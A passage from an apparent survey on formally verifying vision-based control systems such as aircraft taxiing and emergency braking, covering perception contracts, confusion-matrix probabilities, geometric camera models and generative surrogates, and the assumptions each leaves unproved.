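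A 90% share is far from a proof, because the contract has to hold for every image. Even if 300 test images all satisfied it, we could only be 95% confident that no more than 1% of other images violate it. Hsieh and colleagues also warn against reading the share as the probability that the system is safe, because nobody knows how the sampled states and conditions relate to those on a real road.

Contracts can also help engineers decide under which conditions a vehicle may operate. The engineers start with a wide range and narrow it until both correctness and conformance hold. According to Mitra and colleagues, researchers have used this procedure to find light levels and sun angles that are safe for automated landing. But the vehicle can't directly monitor its own contract while it moves, because M(s) depends on the true state, which the vehicle doesn't have access to.

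### Probabilities from a confusion matrix

A network that violates its contract on some images may still be safe enough if such errors are rare. Păsăreanu and colleagues calculated the probability that the full TaxiNet system would fail. They replaced the camera and the network with a table of probabilities estimated from 11,108 labelled images supplied by Boeing.

The aircraft's position is divided into five ranges and its heading into three. A confusion matrix then counts how often the network outputs each range for each true range. For example, the aircraft pointed straight ahead in 7,035 images. The network classified 4,748 of them as "straight", 2,139 as "left" and 148 as "right". Dividing these counts by 7,035 gives probabilities of 0.675, 0.304 and 0.021.

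These probabilities, a simple controller and a coarse model of the aircraft's movement form a Markov chain, a model in which the chance of each next state depends only on the current one. The program PRISM calculates the probability that the chain ever reaches a failure. This took less than 0.1 seconds for a run of about 30 steps, because the chain's size doesn't depend on the size of the network.

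Păsăreanu and colleagues also added a run-time guard, which rejects images on which the network is likely to be wrong. They used a separate set of 5,554 images to find patterns of activity inside the network that occurred only when its error exceeded 1 metre or 5 degrees. If an image shows one of these patterns, the guard rejects it and takes another image, and it aborts after ten rejections in a row. It accepted 9,125 of the 11,108 images (82.1%).

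For an aircraft that starts on the centre line and pointing straight ahead, the published transition probabilities give these chances of failure within three control steps:

| Failure | Without guard | With guard |
|---|---|---|
| More than 8 metres from the centre line | 0.91% | 0.40% |
| Heading error above 35 degrees | 1.7% | 0.76% |

Nearly all the departures from the taxiway are to the right. In the first step, the controller wrongly turns right with probability 0.266, usually because the network outputs a left heading. The aircraft is then right of the line and pointing right. The controller fails to correct this with probability 0.199 in the second step and 0.172 in the third, and the product of the three probabilities is 0.0091.

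Multiplying the probabilities assumes that the errors are independent. If a patch of glare causes the first error, it will probably still be there for the second. In the worst case, the same conditions cause all three errors, and the chance of leaving the taxiway to the right could be as high as 17%. Assuming independence also makes an abort look extremely unlikely, but in thick fog all ten images might fail the check.

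The probabilities are also estimates from a limited number of images. Păsăreanu and colleagues calculated confidence intervals to account for this, but the calculation didn't finish within two hours for runs longer than those in the table. The intervals still assume that the test images represent the images the aircraft will encounter.

Local robustness could serve as a guard if a verifier could check each frame quickly enough. Păsăreanu and colleagues suggested this but didn't do it, because TaxiNet outputs numbers instead of labels and uses units other than ReLUs, and because they had no access to its training data. Such a guard would improve safety only if the network tended to be more accurate on the frames where it is robust.

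Mitra and colleagues describe a follow-up that uses worst-case analysis instead of probabilities. It analyses the aircraft and controller under any sequence of estimates and automatically derives the weakest condition on the estimates that guarantees safety. One version of the condition depends only on the network's outputs, so the aircraft can monitor it while taxiing.

### Writing the camera as a formula

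Contracts and confusion matrices treat the camera and network as a single black box and sample its behaviour. Santa Cruz and Shoukry (2022), in *NNLander-VeriF*, argue that this gives no formal guarantee about perception, so they model the camera mathematically. Their example is an aircraft landing on a runway, which appears in the camera image as two straight lines. Each pixel is 1 if a line passes through it and 0 otherwise.

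The model of an ideal camera divides by distance to make farther objects look smaller, but a ReLU network can't represent division exactly. Santa Cruz and Shoukry avoid the division by describing the aircraft's state by where the ends of the runway's edges appear in the image. In these coordinates, the signs of a few linear expressions determine whether a line crosses a side of a pixel, and ReLUs can compare signs exactly. They build a network with hand-set weights that draws the image, using 68 ReLUs per pixel for each line. A 16×16-pixel image with two lines needs about 35,000 ReLUs.

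They connect this network to the controller, which is also a neural network and turns images directly into commands. The proof then has three steps:

1. Divide the aircraft's states into small regions and calculate the command at the centre of each.
2. Find how far the commands can differ from those at the centres before some run could violate the landing requirement. Call this limit μ.
3. Use an ordinary network verifier to check that every state in a region produces a command within μ of the one at its centre.

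The third step is a local robustness check, but its perturbation set contains the views from nearby aircraft positions instead of arbitrary pixel changes. The tolerance μ comes from the landing requirement, whereas researchers usually choose δ by convention. The method is sound but not complete.

The proof covers only images that the formula can produce, which contain two lines and no clouds, shadows, tyre marks or other aircraft. A runway with different dimensions needs a new model of the camera.

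Mitra and colleagues describe another geometric method, which represents the scene as triangles and searches for regions of positions from which the camera takes exactly the same picture. The network's output is constant within such a region, so the verifier can run the network once instead of proving robustness, and the network can be of any size.

The method is difficult to apply because it needs so many regions. In the runway example above, each pixel covers 5 centimetres of ground, and the line is 0.5 brighter than the tarmac. Moving sideways by about 0.4 millimetres changes a pixel at the edge of the line by one grey level, so no region can be wider than that. The method took about an hour on synthetic road scenes with up to 800 triangle edges. A later version is much faster because it handles sets of similar images together.

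### Generated images in the loop

Most scenes are too complicated to describe with a formula, so researchers train a network to generate the camera's images. This surrogate resembles the decoder that Serrano and colleagues used to test a perception network on its own, but it generates a new image at every step of the closed loop.

Katz and colleagues, who created the taxiing benchmark, modeled the camera with a generative adversarial network (GAN). A GAN learns to produce images that a second network can't distinguish from the training images, which here came from a flight simulator. Their GAN takes the cross-track error, the heading error and two extra numbers, called latents, that account for differences between images of the same state. To make verification feasible, they trained a smaller network to imitate the GAN and connected it to TinyTaxiNet. The combined network has four inputs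 instead of 128 pixels. They divided the starting states into a 128×128 grid of cells and verified the combined system with standard tools.

Cai and colleagues later applied a surrogate to the emergency braking example. They divided its range of distances and speeds into 10,000 cells, each 0.6 metres by 0.3 metres per second. A cell is safe if a car starting from any state in it stops before reaching the obstacle, for every image the surrogate can generate. Their method proved or refuted the safety of about 61% of the cells.

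In September 2026, Akinwande and colleagues resolved the rest. For each cell, they simulated 5,000 random runs, and a collision in any run disproved safety for that cell. If no run collided, they bounded the surrogate, the network and the car's movement together, step by step, until the bounds guaranteed that the car had stopped. If the bounds were too loose, they tightened them or split the cell into smaller pieces.

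Errors in the bounds accumulate over a run of up to 238 steps. The verifier can therefore also work backwards from the collision and calculate a set containing every state from which the car could still crash in the remaining time. If the forward set at some step doesn't overlap the backward set, the cell is safe. This backward analysis accounted for 3,774 of the 6,536 proofs.

| Images and method | Proved safe | Refuted | Open | GPU-hours |
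|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grey, Cai and colleagues | 2,669 | 3,463 | 3,868 | 374 |
| Grey, new method | 6,536 | 3,464 | 0 | 1,043 |
| Colour, new method | 4,677 | 3,498 | 1,825 | 550 |

Most of the refuted cells provide little evidence about perception, because about 3,300 cells contain a state from which even full braking comes too late under the benchmark's equations. The network and the controller can therefore be responsible for only about 150 of the 3,464 refutations on grey images. The car stops in nearly all the cells where stopping is physically possible.

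This is a strong result about the surrogate system, but the grey images are a poor imitation of the camera's. Akinwande and colleagues compared them with frames from a driving simulator and found a structural similarity of 0.449, where 1 means identical. The GAN reproduces the scene's average brightness but loses its structure. The GAN's training images are unpublished, so part of the gap may come from differences between the scenes they show and those in the simulator.

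For colour images, they replaced the GAN with a smaller network, which they call a stochastic world model. It has about 29,000 parameters, against 3.86 million in the earlier colour GAN, and reaches a similarity of 0.823. Its only latent is the height of the sun, from 0 to 90 degrees, so a proof over this latent covers a known range of conditions, whereas a GAN's latents have no physical meaning. The proof allows the sun to change height between frames, which makes it stricter than necessary.

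The colour result is unfinished. Akinwande and colleagues had not yet analysed 1,822 of the 1,825 open cells, and they estimate that the whole benchmark would take about 3,600 GPU-hours. They also replaced the benchmark's perception network with one that is easier to verify but less accurate, with a mean error of 0.38 metres instead of 0.17.

Geng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems*, remove the latents, so their surrogate generates one image per state. They train it to be most accurate on the pixels that affect the controller, and to make the controller give the same command as it would on the real image. On four control tasks, including braking, the verifier's bounds on the safety margin were 1.9 to 69 times narrower than with a GAN. Part of this gain comes from a weaker guarantee, because a surrogate with one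 image per state can't represent changes in light or weather.

### What remains unproved

Akinwande and colleagues acknowledge that "no formal guarantee relates the surrogate to the camera it replaces". Every method in this section has a similar gap, though not in the same place:

| Proof | What it uses for perception | What it leaves unproved |
|---|---|---|
| Robustness | the network alone | the network is accurate at reference images, and real images stay close to them |
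| Perception contract | a set of allowed estimates for each state | every real estimate lies in the set |
| Confusion matrix | measured error probabilities | future images resemble the test images, and errors are independent |
| Geometric camera | a formula for a simple scene, plus the network | the real scene looks like the simple one |
| Surrogate | an image generator, plus the network | the generator can produce every image that the camera can |

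A robustness proof assumes that images change by at most ε. This is often false in ordinary weather, since fog and shadows can change images by far more than the usual ε. A contract can still hold in fog, because it only requires the estimate to stay within an allowed set, however much the pixels change. It is also easier to test, since engineers can drive a vehicle fitted with accurate position sensors and look for estimates outside that set.

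A robustness bound could in principle connect a surrogate to the camera. If every real image lay within η of the generated one, the network's estimates from the two images would differ by at most Lη, where L is the network's Lipschitz constant. For the colour world model, the root-mean-square pixel error on new simulator frames is 0.118, so η must be at least that large. A braking network that can output both 0 and 60 metres has an L of at least 60 in the L∞ distance. The bound is therefore at least 7 metres, which is too loose to be much use near an obstacle.

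Geng and colleagues avoid this loss by directly comparing the controller's commands on real and generated images. In their braking task, where commands run from 0 to 1, the average difference over the test images was 0.025. But a proof would need a limit on the difference that holds for every image.
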